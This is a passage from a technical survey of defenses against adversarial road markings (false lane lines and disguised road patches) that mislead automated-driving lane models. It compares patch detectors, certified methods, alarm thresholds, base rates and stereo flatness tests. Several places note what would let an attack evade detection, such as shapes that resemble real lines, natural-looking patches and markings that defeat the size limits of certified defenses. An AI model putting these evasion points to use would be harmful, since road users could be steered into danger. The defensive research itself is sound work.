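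False lines sometimes look different from real ones. The stickers in the Tesla tests were much thinner than a lane line, and a line that crosses the lane diagonally is unusual. Because context affects the anomaly score, a badly placed line might score a little higher. But roads contain half-removed old lines, temporary lines at roadworks and lines that branch off at exits, and a detector sensitive enough to flag the false line would probably flag many of these too. The attacker can choose a shape that resembles these lines and a place where they are common.

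A car can recognize a well-painted false line only by comparing the line's position with independent evidence of where the lane runs, such as a detailed map.

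## Training detectors on flat patches and hardening them against attack

A detector that relies on appearance cannot pick out a plain false line, but it might learn to recognize a dirty road patch. Developers could train a lost-cargo detector on flat patterns, add a network built to find adversarial patches, or include attacks in the training. Each option raises false alarms, lowers accuracy on clean images, or adds computing time.

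### Pasting flat textures onto the road

Standard outlier exposure uses everyday objects, which does little to train a detector to respond to stains. Flat-patch outlier exposure would instead paste patterns onto the road surface and label them as anomalies. Vojir and colleagues did something similar when they painted polygons onto roads to train JSR-Net, though few of the polygons looked like a stained repair.

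The perspective has to be right, because a flat square does not look square from a car. Suppose a camera with a focal length of f pixels sits h metres above a level road. A point on the road Z metres ahead and X metres to the side then appears at

distance from the image centre line = f · X / Z

distance below the horizon = f · h / Z

For the Lost and Found camera, again assumed to sit 1.2 m above the road, a one-metre square that begins 10 m ahead is 230 pixels wide at its near edge and 25 pixels high. At 30 m it is 77 pixels wide and 3 pixels high. Without this foreshortening, the pattern would look like an upright poster, and the detector would learn to find upright posters instead of flat road markings.

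The patch's lighting also has to match the road's. Blum and colleagues left out editing steps that need a 3D model of the object, such as adding shadows. A flat sheet is easier to light because it casts almost no shadow and only needs the light and shade that already fall on the road. The later editing steps in their method, including motion blur, distance-dependent blur and colour noise, would still be useful.

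A detector trained on pasted flat textures may learn to find traces of the editing, a risk that Blum and colleagues also saw with pasted objects. Suppose a developer pastes only 1,000 adversarial patterns into the training images. Every region with an edited edge is then an anomaly, so a detector that finds edited edges gets a perfect training score. If the developer also pastes in 1,000 ordinary repairs by the same procedure and labels them as road, an edited edge indicates an anomaly only half the time, and the detector has to learn to distinguish adversarial patterns from repairs.

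The method is also most likely to fail on those repairs. A well-made dirty road patch has the colour, outline and position of a repair and differs only in its arrangement of light and dark areas. If the detector cannot learn that difference, training will teach it either to ignore both or to flag both. Developers would also have to accept worse scores on the existing benchmarks, which label markings as normal road.

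### Networks trained to find patches

Some researchers train a separate network whose only task is to locate adversarial patches. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, protect object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, in three steps:

1. They attack an object detector to produce 55,000 images with square patches, and train a segmentation network to mark the patch pixels.
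2. They attack the segmentation network itself, looking for patches that it misses, and train it on those too.
3. A shape completion algorithm fills in the parts of a patch that the network missed. The protected system then receives the image with the whole patch blacked out.

Shape completion tries every square of the permitted sizes and keeps each one that differs from the network's mask by at most a share γ of the square's area. If the true patch is among the squares kept, the final mask is guaranteed to cover all of it. With γ = 0.2 and a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the network can get up to 2,000 pixels wrong without breaking the guarantee, but an attacker may cause more errors than that. On a road, the algorithm would also need trapezoids instead of squares because of the perspective.

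*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) also marks patches pixel by pixel, but it replaces them with the average colour and makes no assumption about their shape. Xu, Xiao and colleagues first train the patch detector on patches optimized only against the protected model. Once the detector works reasonably well, they switch to patches optimized against both the model and the detector. Starting with these would not work, because an untrained detector gives the attack random gradients.

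The table shows how both defenses performed. The measure is mean average precision for the object detector and accuracy for the two image classifiers.

| Defense and images | Patch size | Defended, no attack | Attacked, no defense | Defended, attack ignores the defense | Defended, attack targets both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete, everyday photographs (COCO) | 100 by 100 pixels | 49.0% | 14.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
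| PatchZero, everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 2% of the image | 81.5% | 14.4% | 75.6% | 55.5% |
| PatchZero, aerial and satellite images (RESISC-45) | 9% of the image | 92.9% | 3.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |

Most of the improvement in Segment and Complete came from training against attacks on the patch finder. Under the joint attack, the score was 18.7% without this training and 40.5% with it, and shape completion added the rest. However, one training pass through the COCO images took eight hours on ten graphics cards.

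Neither defense has results on driving images. The most realistic test used 138 photographs of printed patches. Segment and Complete reduced the success rate of attacks in that test from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from about 11 successes to 3.

Both methods also depend on patches that stand out. Xu and colleagues chose their approach because adversarial patches tend to have strong textures unlike those of natural images. In most of their tests, Liu and colleagues let the attacker change the patch's pixels without limit. When they imposed tighter and tighter limits, the patches became harder to see and the defense became weaker. A dirty road patch has to stay inconspicuous, so it would probably be harder to find than the patches in the table, although its size would help the defender.

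### Patches unlike the training ones

A carmaker cannot collect every pattern an attacker might use. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested how well detectors recognize patches that are new to them. They added ten patches of different styles to everyday photographs and trained simple classifiers to decide whether an image contained a patch, based on features from one of two image recognition networks, VGG16 or a vision transformer.

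When the training and test images contained the same patch, the best combination of classifier and features was right 99% of the time. Kumar and Agarwal then trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. The classifiers that had been nearly perfect lost the most accuracy. The best combination for new patches, a linear classifier with transformer features, averaged 79.9% on one set of photographs and 76.9% on the other. Accuracy also depended heavily on the training patch, ranging from 59% to 80% for a linear classifier with VGG16 features. A high detection rate on familiar patches is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on new ones, and a carmaker would have to test a detector on textures made by a different method from those in its training.

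Training on more varied patches helps. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, created 94 types of patch with 13 attack methods and retrained three published defenses on them. They also tested the defenses on two types of patch left out of the training. The table shows an object detector's average precision at finding people in the attacked images.

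| Defense | Unseen patch "AdvCloak", before | After retraining | Unseen patch "AdvTshirt", before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 4.2% | 71.3% | 34.3% | 64.5% |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3% | 22.4% | 8.2% | 37.5% |
| NAPGuard | 52.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% | 70.9% |

Retraining helped in all six cases, though Ad-YOLO improved by only four points on one patch. This suggests using both random patterns and patterns optimized against many lane models by several methods for flat-patch outlier exposure.

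Natural-looking patches were the hardest to defend against. NAPGuard improved person detection by 43 percentage points against a conspicuous patch, but by only 8 and 3 points against two natural-looking ones. Zheng and colleagues argue that natural-looking patches differ too much from the ones the defenses trained on. Many researchers instead attribute the difficulty to a lack of fine detail in natural patches, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail. Consistent with their argument, adding natural-looking patches to the training raised NAPGuard's result on the two natural-looking types from 79% and 71% to about 85% and 86%.

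The natural-looking patches also did much less damage. Without any defense, the object detector's average precision was 71% to 73% with these patches and 37% with the conspicuous one. An attack disguised as a road repair would probably be weakened by a similar amount.

### Looking for effects inside the lane model

A pattern that is only an odd texture to a separate detector may be easier to detect from the internal values of the network it attacks. *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2023) presents Z-Mask, a defense that looks for areas where the protected network's internal values are much higher than on clean images. It combines a map from the early layers with one from the deep layers and masks the suspicious area if the overall excess passes a threshold. Rossolini and colleagues tested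 it on semantic segmentation and object detection, with digital and printed patches, and report better detection than earlier methods.

Z-Mask ranked only eighth of nine defenses in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, but it held up relatively well when the attacker knew about it. Their explanation is convincing: patches work by producing excessive activation, so an attacker who suppresses it also weakens the attack. They also found PAD robust, which they attribute to its complex segmentation model making gradients hard to use. That explanation is less convincing, since obscured gradients did not protect earlier segmentation models. Zheng and colleagues found Segment and Complete easy to bypass, although Liu and colleagues had measured almost no loss under their own joint attack.

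*SpaNN*, by Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), removes the need for a single threshold. It takes the activation map M from the first layer of the protected network and marks every position where

M ≥ β · max(M)

SpaNN repeats this for a series of values of β between 0 and 1. For each value, it counts the marked positions, groups them into clusters, and measures the number of clusters and how tightly they are packed. A small network then classifies the image from how these measurements change with β. An attacker therefore has to imitate the whole curve, whereas with a single known threshold it would be enough to keep the activation normal at that value. SpaNN was at least 86% accurate for object detection and at least 97% for image classification, whatever the number of patches.

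Such a check would have to run on the lane model, since that is the network under attack. The dirty road patch may not trigger it, because the first layer of a vision network responds mostly to local contrast and the patch has to stay darker than the lane lines. The lane lines would probably produce the highest activation, and the check would mark much of the patch only at low values of β, where it would also mark rough asphalt. A plain white line should look normal at every value of β.

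Detectors can also use changes between video frames. Defenses that analyse each frame separately are often too slow for a car, as Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023) point out in *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications*. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes a check for automated vehicles that needs less computation. It compares the network's output for the current frame with that for an earlier one, and searches for a patch only if the two differ too much. The search computes which pixels contribute most to the difference and covers the areas where they are dense. This suits attacks that make an object suddenly vanish from the output, but a road patch comes into view gradually, so the lane model's output might never change abruptly enough to start the search.

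### Training an anomaly detector on attacks

*PatchGuard* applies adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, to anomaly localization in factory and medical images. Nafez and colleagues argue that earlier detectors cannot be hardened in this way because they never see an anomaly during training. An attack that makes an anomaly look normal then falls outside anything they have learned. PatchGuard therefore creates its own anomalies:

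1. A standard image recognition network finds the part of a normal image that shows the main object. It does this for the original and several slightly altered versions, and PatchGuard multiplies the resulting maps so that only areas highlighted in all of them remain.
2. PatchGuard picks a point in that area and draws a rectangle around it, with each side 5% to 30% of the image's, rotated by up to 45°.
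3. It distorts the contents of the rectangle strongly and leaves the rest unchanged. The location of the artificial anomaly is therefore known exactly.
4. A vision transformer divides the image into tiles and gives each one an anomaly score. The correct answer is "anomalous" if more than 5% of the tile's pixels lie in the rectangle.
5. For each normal and each distorted image, an attack with ten steps changes every colour value by up to 8/255 to make the network's error as large as possible. The network trains on the original and attacked versions together.

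The loss has an extra term that encourages each tile to draw on many other tiles instead of a few. Nafez and colleagues found that images were harder to attack when the network did this.

The table shows how much each part contributes on MVTec AD, a dataset of factory products. The figures are the AUROC for locating anomalies, before and after an attack with 1,000 steps.

| Detector | No attack | Attacked |
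|---|---|---|
| GLASS, an earlier detector | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| GLASS with adversarial training | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| PatchGuard with simple cut-and-paste anomalies | 83.9% | 60.8% |
| PatchGuard without the extra loss term | 93.5% | 65.3% |
| PatchGuard | 92.7% | 73.8% |

Adversarial training alone did little for GLASS, so the rest of the detector's design matters too. Averaged over eight datasets, PatchGuard reached 81.1% under attack. Without an attack it reached 94.8%, about three points below the best earlier method. The gap was wider when the task was to decide whether a whole image is normal, where PatchGuard averaged 89.3% without an attack and the best earlier method 98.1%. For a car that rarely meets an attack, a loss of this size would mean more false alarms or more missed cargo every day.

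This training method would adapt easily to roads. A developer could distort pieces of asphalt instead of pasting in objects such as sofas, which fits Nafez and colleagues' preference for anomalies that resemble normal data. The attack used in training would have to change, because lightening asphalt from a brightness of 100 to 150 is a change of 50/255, far beyond PatchGuard's limit. The new attack should follow the constraints on a road patch and cover many distances and viewing angles.

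It is also unclear whether the extra loss term would help against patches. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) warn that a patch could manipulate a transformer's attention across the whole image. A network that spreads its attention widely could be more vulnerable to a patch that fills much of the road.

### Proving an upper limit on confidence

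Tests can only show that known attacks fail, while a proof can cover every attack within fixed limits. One technique, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of each part of a network. If a neuron computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. The method uses each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's, ending with the logits.

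The ranges of the logits give an upper limit on the network's confidence. Let u be the highest possible logit for road and l₁, l₂, … the lowest possible logits for the other classes. Then

p(road) ≤ exp(u) / [exp(u) + exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + …]

Suppose there are three classes, and an attacker can raise the road logit of an unfamiliar object to at most 1.5 and lower the other two logits no further than 0. The probability of road then cannot exceed 4.48 / 6.48, or 69%. If the maximum probabilities of the other two classes are no higher, the anomaly score based on the highest softmax probability is at least 0.31, whatever the attacker does. A developer can train the network to keep this guaranteed minimum high for a set of outliers.

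The ranges widen with every layer and with the size of the permitted change. If the road score could reach 4 and the others could fall to −2, the limit on confidence would be 99.5% and the proof would be useless. These proofs are therefore most useful for very small changes, and a road patch makes large ones. A proof for one unfamiliar image also does not apply to a different one. For a marking, however, high confidence in "road" is correct, so a developer would first have to decide which flat patterns should get low confidence, as in flat-patch outlier exposure.

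### Certified detection by covering the patch

Yatsura and colleagues certify segmentation against patches in another way, which works with any segmentation network and needs no retraining. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, assumes a maximum patch size. For certified detection it works as follows:

1. It covers a vertical strip of the image that is at least as wide as the largest patch.
2. An inpainting network fills in the strip, and the segmentation network labels the result.
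3. It repeats this with the strip in other positions, spaced so closely that at least one of them hides any possible patch completely.
4. It compares all these label maps with that of the original image and raises an alert at every pixel where they disagree.

In an image 2,048 pixels wide, strips of 300 pixels would need 19 positions to cover every patch up to 200 pixels wide. The guarantee holds for each pixel on which all label maps of the clean image agree. If an added patch changes the label of such a pixel, the label map for the strip that hides the patch still has the old label, and the method raises an alert because the labels disagree. No optimization of the patch can avoid this, as long as the patch stays within the assumed size.

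A stronger version, certified recovery, also restores the correct label. For example, it can use five masked images that each show a different set of columns from the picture. A patch can touch at most two of them, so the other three still form a majority. The inpainting network must fill in most of each image, which greatly reduces accuracy.

Yatsura and colleagues tested both on ADE20K, a collection of general indoor and outdoor scenes, with a transformer network:

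| | Certified detection | Certified recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Largest patch | 1% of the image | 0.5% of the image |
| Pixels with a correct and certified label | 64% | 46% |
| Segmentation accuracy (mIoU), originally 53.1% | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| False alerts on clean images | 20% of correctly labelled pixels | None, since it raises no alerts |

Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged, and its results remained good for patches of up to 5% of the image. But it falsely flags a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels, far more than the lost-cargo detectors do. Detection is also slow, and checking the 2,000 test images took about two hours on five graphics cards, equivalent to 18 seconds per image on one card. A car at 45 mph would travel about 360 m in that time.

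The dirty road patch also exceeds the size limits. In the earlier example with the Lost and Found camera, it fills about 8% of the image and is 1,240 pixels wide, so each strip would have to hide more than half of the image. More importantly, the guarantee covers only the segmentation labels. If the patched area is still labeled "road", the method correctly raises no alert, even while the lane model steers the car out of its lane.

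The table compares what the methods assume and what they offer.

| Method | What it needs to know about the attack | What it detects | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-patch outlier exposure | Examples of likely textures and sizes | Odd flat patterns on the road | Nothing |
| Segment and Complete | Examples of patches, possible shapes and sizes | Areas that look like a patch | Full coverage of the patch, if the first mask is accurate enough |
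| PatchZero | Examples of patches | Pixels with an unnatural texture | Nothing |
| Z-Mask | No patch size, but access to the attacked network | Excessive activation | Nothing |
| SpaNN | Examples of attacked images, access to the attacked network | Unusual clusters of activation | Nothing |
| PatchGuard | The largest change per pixel | Locally distorted areas | Nothing |
| Interval bounds | The largest change per pixel | Unfamiliar content | A limit on confidence near each image checked |
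| Demasked Smoothing, detection | The largest patch size | Labels that change when part of the image is covered | An alert if a patch changes a certified label |

### Masking the lane model's input

A developer could apply the covering method to the lane model instead of the segmentation network. The system would hide part of the road, fill it in, rerun the lane model and compare the new driving path with the original. A large difference would mean that the steering depends heavily on the hidden area. This test does not depend on what the marking looks like, so it could respond even to a plain false line.

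This method would work best for small markings. Masking the 1.5 m sticker used in the Tesla tests would remove the false lane and leave most of the road visible. Masking a 36 m patch would cover nearly all the road that matters for steering, leaving the inpainting network little from which to infer the lane lines. The method would also raise false alarms on harmless roads. Where a single worn line is the only guide to the lane, covering it changes the path as much as covering a false line would, so comparing the paths cannot distinguish a real line from a false one.

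## From a score map to an alarm

An anomaly segmenter outputs a score for every pixel in every frame, but a car has to decide whether to warn the driver, slow down or do nothing. To turn the scores into a decision, the software discards regions off the road, applies a threshold, deletes specks and checks whether the remaining regions persist over several frames. These steps reduce false alarms but can also remove a real marking.

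### Restricting the scores to the road

High scores often occur in harmless parts of the picture. Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road*, found that Mask2Anomaly and the maximum softmax score both rated trees and sky as anomalous. They lowered the trees' scores by adding text descriptions of the known classes. This raised AP from 79.5% to 82.7% on the internet photographs of RoadAnomaly, but left it at 60.5% on the validation images of RoadObstacle21, where only the road is evaluated. A detector for markings could avoid such errors by ignoring everything off the road.

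The benchmark takes the road area from its labels, but a car has to predict it. *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (Shoeb, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete pipeline that does this on unlabelled video. Mask2Former predicts the road, and a closing step expands the road mask and then shrinks it, which fills gaps where an obstacle may lie. The pipeline keeps only the detections inside the mask. A small classifier then removes regions whose entropy, shape and position resemble those of known false alarms.

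The table shows the average F1 for whole objects on three sets of video, comparing the full chain, a version with a perfect road mask, and a version without the classifier.

| Videos | Full chain | Perfect road mask | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS, 20 real sequences | 53.6% | 68.9% | 19.7% |
| WOS, 44 real sequences | 48.5% | 73.9% | 28.3% |
| CWL, 26 simulated sequences | 60.2% | 63.9% | 23.0% |

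Many false alarms lay on the sidewalk, which the predicted mask sometimes included. For adversarial markings, it is worse if the mask leaves out part of the road. Closing fills only narrow gaps, so if a patch causes the network to label a lane-wide area as sidewalk, as one did in the tests by Shekhar and colleagues, the chain deletes the alarm where the patch lies. The classifier could also delete the alarm on a patch if its training examples include alarms on stains and repairs, because the labels treat those as errors and it learns to delete similar alarms.

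### Choosing a threshold without labels

Chan and colleagues choose the threshold δ* for each detector from the labels of the test images:

δ* = the δ with the highest value of 2 · precision(δ) · recall(δ) / [precision(δ) + recall(δ)]

A car cannot do this, because it does not know which pixels are obstacles. Chan and colleagues also based their 50-pixel size filter for RoadObstacle21 on the smallest labelled obstacles. At an overlap limit of 0.5, the filter reduced maximized entropy's false regions from 758 to 158, and the number of missed obstacles stayed at 177.

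A carmaker could instead record ordinary drives and raise the threshold until the number of alarms is acceptable. This needs no labelled anomalies, only roads where attacks are very unlikely. The carmaker should count alarms directly, because pixel rates are hard to convert into alarm counts. Liu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 0.06% on RoadObstacle21 for OoDDINO combined with residual pattern learning. In an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels with the same share of road, that is about 490 wrongly flagged pixels. They could form one large blob, nine regions that just pass the size filter, or specks that the filter removes.

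Showing that the alarm rate is low takes a lot of driving. If alarms occur independently and none occurs in 3,000 km, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 km, since the chance of seeing none at that rate is e⁻³, or about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per million km would take three million km without an alarm.

*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) avoids a preset threshold. Its detector divides the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model and determines whether each segment's features are more likely for an obstacle or for free road. This amounts to a fixed cut-off of 1 on the likelihood ratio, which implicitly assumes that obstacle and road segments are equally common. If only 1% of segments were obstacles, the ratio would have to exceed 99 before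 an obstacle became more probable than free road.

The detector also misses many small objects because it places its prompts on an even grid, and an object between two grid points may get no segment. A stain without a clear outline could also get no segment.

### Confirming over several frames

Shoeb and colleagues' method links a region to one in the previous frame if the two overlap enough and their centres are close, then discards every track shorter than ten frames. Suppose a similar rule raises an alarm only if the detector flags a region in at least seven of ten frames, and that frames are independent. A reflection flagged in 10% of frames would trigger the alarm in about one in 110,000 ten-frame windows, while a marking flagged in 90% of frames would trigger it 98.7% of the time. An ordinary road repair flagged in 90% of frames would trigger it just as often, because the rule filters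 out intermittent detections but not persistent ones.

The rule also delays the alarm by half a second (ten frames at 20 frames per second), during which a car at 45 mph travels 10 m. In simulation, Sato and colleagues' patches pushed the car out of its lane in only about 0.9 seconds, so the count has to begin while the patch is still well ahead of the car.

Confirmation also helps an attacker whose marking exceeds the threshold only occasionally. In the earlier example, a score with a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold in each of 50 frames had a 64% chance of raising an alarm when one frame was enough. If the alarm requires seven out of ten frames to exceed the threshold, the chance is practically zero.

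Thin markings are also hard to track. At 45 mph and 20 frames per second, the car moves 1 m between frames. If a 1.5 m sticker lies along the road 10 m ahead of the Lost and Found camera, its images in successive frames overlap by only about 20%, compared with more than 80% for a 36 m patch at the same distance. Shoeb and colleagues' tracker does not predict motion, so it might treat the sticker's two images as different objects.

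Video models could make the scores themselves steadier. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compares image and video methods on four sets of driving footage. It measures the share of pixels that a method labels correctly throughout a clip, and combines the shares for obstacles and background so that a method cannot do well by flagging everything. On the longest sequences, about 1,190 frames each, the paper's adapted version of the video model SAM 2 scored 8.3 out of 100, while Mask2Anomaly scored 0.02. On the much shorter SOS sequences, the simple maximum logit scored 60.2 and the video model scored 43.3.

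Using more frames did not reliably help. When Rai and colleagues increased the video model's input from two frames to eight, its AP on SOS fell from 65% to 17%. They suspect that the frames, taken three times a second, were too far apart. All the methods also raised many false alarms on Indian roads, and more at night, so a model can be consistent from frame to frame and still be wrong on unfamiliar roads.

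*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* describes a video benchmark that includes a measure of accuracy accounting for computing delay. For road patches, this would be more informative than accuracy on still images, because a correct alarm can come too late.

### How many alarms would be real

In Chan and colleagues' 2021 comparison, the maximized entropy method raised 151 false alarms on RoadObstacle21, or 0.46 per image. At that rate, it would raise about nine false alarms per second on video from a camera recording 20 frames per second.

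Newer detectors do better, though the 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues gives F1 scores without counts. The dataset has 388 obstacles, so if a detector raises as many false alarms as it misses obstacles, both numbers equal 388 × (1 − F1). Under that assumption, the survey's best average F1, 78.4%, corresponds to about 84 false alarms, or 0.26 per image. OoDDINO's 89.9% corresponds to about 39, or 0.12 per image. As a check, the formula gives 178 for maximized entropy, which had 158 false alarms and 177 misses at an overlap limit of 0.5.

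Even 0.12 per image would be more than two false alarms per second, but RoadObstacle21 contains deliberately difficult scenes, and every image shows an obstacle. An older system gives an idea of how much lower the rate can be in ordinary driving. In *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars*, Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues (2016) measured about 0.5 false alarms per frame on Lost and Found, but one every 2 km in practice. At 50 km/h and the system's 22 frames per second, 2 km take about 3,200 frames, so the rate on the dataset was roughly 1,600 times as high. Ramos and colleagues explain that the dataset was meant to highlight rare challenges, including "unusual drawings on the road surface". These drawings are the closest thing to adversarial markings in the dataset, and flagging them counted as a false alarm.

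Attacks are presumably so rare that even a low false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones. Let r be the number of attacks per km, d the share of attacks detected and f the number of false alarms per km. Then

share of alarms that are real = r · d / (r · d + f)

Nobody knows r, so the table assumes one attack per million km and a detection rate of 95%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million km | Real alarms |
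|---|---|---|
| One per 2 km | 500,000 | 1 in 526,000 |
| One per 1,000 km | 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| One per 100,000 km | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| One per million km | 1 | 1 in 2 |

With one false alarm per 1,000 km, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms caused by real attacks only from 1 in 1,050 to 1 in 1,001, so lowering the false alarm rate matters far more. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would get 15 false alarms a year and encounter an attack about once every 67 years.

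Whether such an alarm is useful depends on how the car responds to it. If 1 alarm in 1,050 is real, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in an attack is more than about 1,050 times the harm or inconvenience it causes in a false alarm. Asking the driver to put both hands on the wheel might be worthwhile, since the attack can steer a car into oncoming traffic. Hard braking on a motorway probably would not be, because it can itself cause a crash.

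### The stereo plane test

The system must also determine whether an anomaly is a crate or a marking, because the car should avoid a crate but rely less on its lane model near a marking. The two differ in height, which Pinggera and colleagues measure with two cameras mounted 21 cm apart. A point in the scene appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and this shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearer points.

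On an upright surface facing the car, all points are about equally far away, so the disparity is constant. On a level road, lower image rows show nearer points, so the disparity grows steadily from row to row. For a small patch of the image, both cases follow the same formula, where y is the image row:

disparity = a · y + b

For an upright surface a is zero, and for a level road it is the distance between the cameras divided by their height above the road. The test compares the two explanations for each patch:

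1. It finds the road-like plane, tilted by at most 25° from level, that best maps the patch in the left image onto the right image.
2. It does the same for an upright plane, tilted by at most 45° from vertical.
3. It adds up the squared brightness differences that remain, F_road and F_upright.
4. If the image noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is (F_road − F_upright) / (2σ²). The test reports an obstacle if this exceeds ln γ, where γ is a chosen threshold.

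Suppose σ² is 4 and γ is 1,000, so ln γ is 6.9. A patch on a crate might have F_road = 400 and F_upright = 240, which gives (400 − 240) / 8 = 20. This is above 6.9, so the test classifies the patch as an obstacle. A painted pattern with the two values reversed gives −20, which is strong evidence that it is flat.

The test can detect objects 5 cm high at 20 m. The geometry shows why this is close to the limit. If the top of an object of height h is at distance Z, its disparity differs from that of the road behind it by

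f · B · h / (H · Z)

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and H their height. With f = 2,300, B = 0.21 m and an assumed H of 1.2 m, a 5 cm object at 20 m differs from the road by one pixel and is six pixels tall. At 40 m, both numbers halve. Ramos and colleagues likewise put the range for very small obstacles at less than 40 m. A sheet 1 mm thick differs from the road by only 0.04 pixels even at 10 m, so the test cannot tell it from paint.

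Recognizing a long patch as flat is easier than recognizing a small object as upright. Sato and colleagues' longest patch covers about 33 image rows if it begins 40 m ahead. Across those rows, disparity changes by 5.7 pixels on a flat surface but stays constant on an upright one. Software that fits one plane to the whole flagged region could therefore recognize the patch as flat two seconds before a car at 45 mph reaches it.

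The test gives a result only where the image has enough texture, which a stained patch has but an evenly grey sheet may lack. The result can also be wrong. The test missed a low piece of square timber in one of Pinggera and colleagues' scenes, and Ramos and colleagues show a false obstacle caused by a horizontal shadow and slightly misaligned cameras.

### Flat but odd

A region that looks anomalous and is geometrically flat is a candidate marking. Lost-cargo systems discard such regions because a car can drive over them. To look for adversarial markings, developers could keep them as a separate class:

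| Appearance | Upright | Flat | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Possible obstacle | Road | Probably road |
| Odd | Obstacle | Candidate marking | Possible obstacle until the car is closer |

Ramos and colleagues combined an appearance network with the plane test, and their formula shows how a marking gets lost. It takes the confidence in an obstacle from the network (u), the plane test (g) and a simpler disparity check (v), along with the assumed share of obstacles p₀:

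p = p₀·u·g·v / [p₀·u·g·v + (1 − p₀)(1 − u)(1 − g)(1 − v)]

The system reports an obstacle if the estimated obstacle probability p is above 0.7. Ramos and colleagues set the prior probability p₀ to 0.5 to favour detection, although the true share of obstacles in their data is below 0.01. If the plane test finds no obstacle, its score g is set to the neutral value 0.5.

Suppose the network is 95% confident that a marking is not road. For a patch 216 rows high, the disparity check leaves almost no doubt that the surface is flat, so v is nearly zero, p is about 0.2%, and the system discards the patch. For a marking only 20 rows high, v is about 0.29 and p is 89%, so the system reports a false obstacle. With p₀ = 0.01, p would fall to 7% and the system would discard this marking too.

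The same study also gives an idea of how reliable the flat-but-odd class would be. The table shows its results on Lost and Found.

| Detector | Obstacles found | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance network alone | 73.8% | 0.103 |
| Plane test alone | 55.4% | 0.573 |
| Both must agree | 42.1% | 0.009 |
| Either is enough | 84.1% | 0.669 |

The network found 73.8% of the obstacles, but the plane test confirmed only 42.1% of all obstacles. A rule that treats every unconfirmed detection as a candidate marking would therefore mislabel about three in ten real obstacles, many of them probably too far away for the plane test. A car should call something flat only when it is close enough to measure the height of an object that size. The plane test also did not confirm more than nine in ten of the network's false alarms, so most of those would become candidate markings too.

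Lidar measures distance directly, so it would work on an evenly grey sheet, where the stereo test is inconclusive. Its limited resolution makes small objects harder to detect. Beams 0.2° apart are 7 cm apart at 20 m, so a 5 cm object can lie between two of them. A 36 m patch would still receive thousands of laser points, enough to show that it is flat.

However, height measurements cannot show that a flat surface looks odd, so the rule still needs a good camera image. Chan and colleagues tested camera-only detectors on a dataset recorded with lidar, in which the pictures are deliberately dark or blurred. The best detector missed 1,100 of 1,203 obstacles, and it would probably miss markings in such pictures too.

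Height also doesn't distinguish adversarial markings from harmless flat things that can look odd, such as oil stains, repairs, manhole covers, wet leaves, chalk drawings and flattened cardboard. The rule prevents a car from braking for them as if they were crates, but as an alarm for attacks it still has the base-rate problem.

When a car finds a candidate marking, it could therefore run a second test that takes more compute, such as masking that region in the lane model's input and checking whether the planned path changes. Masking most stains should barely change it. If the second test removed 99% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, one false alarm per 1,000 km would become one per 100,000 km, and 1 alarm in 12 would be real instead of 1 in 1,050. These rates are assumptions, and they would be hardest to reach for patches that cover most of the visible lane.
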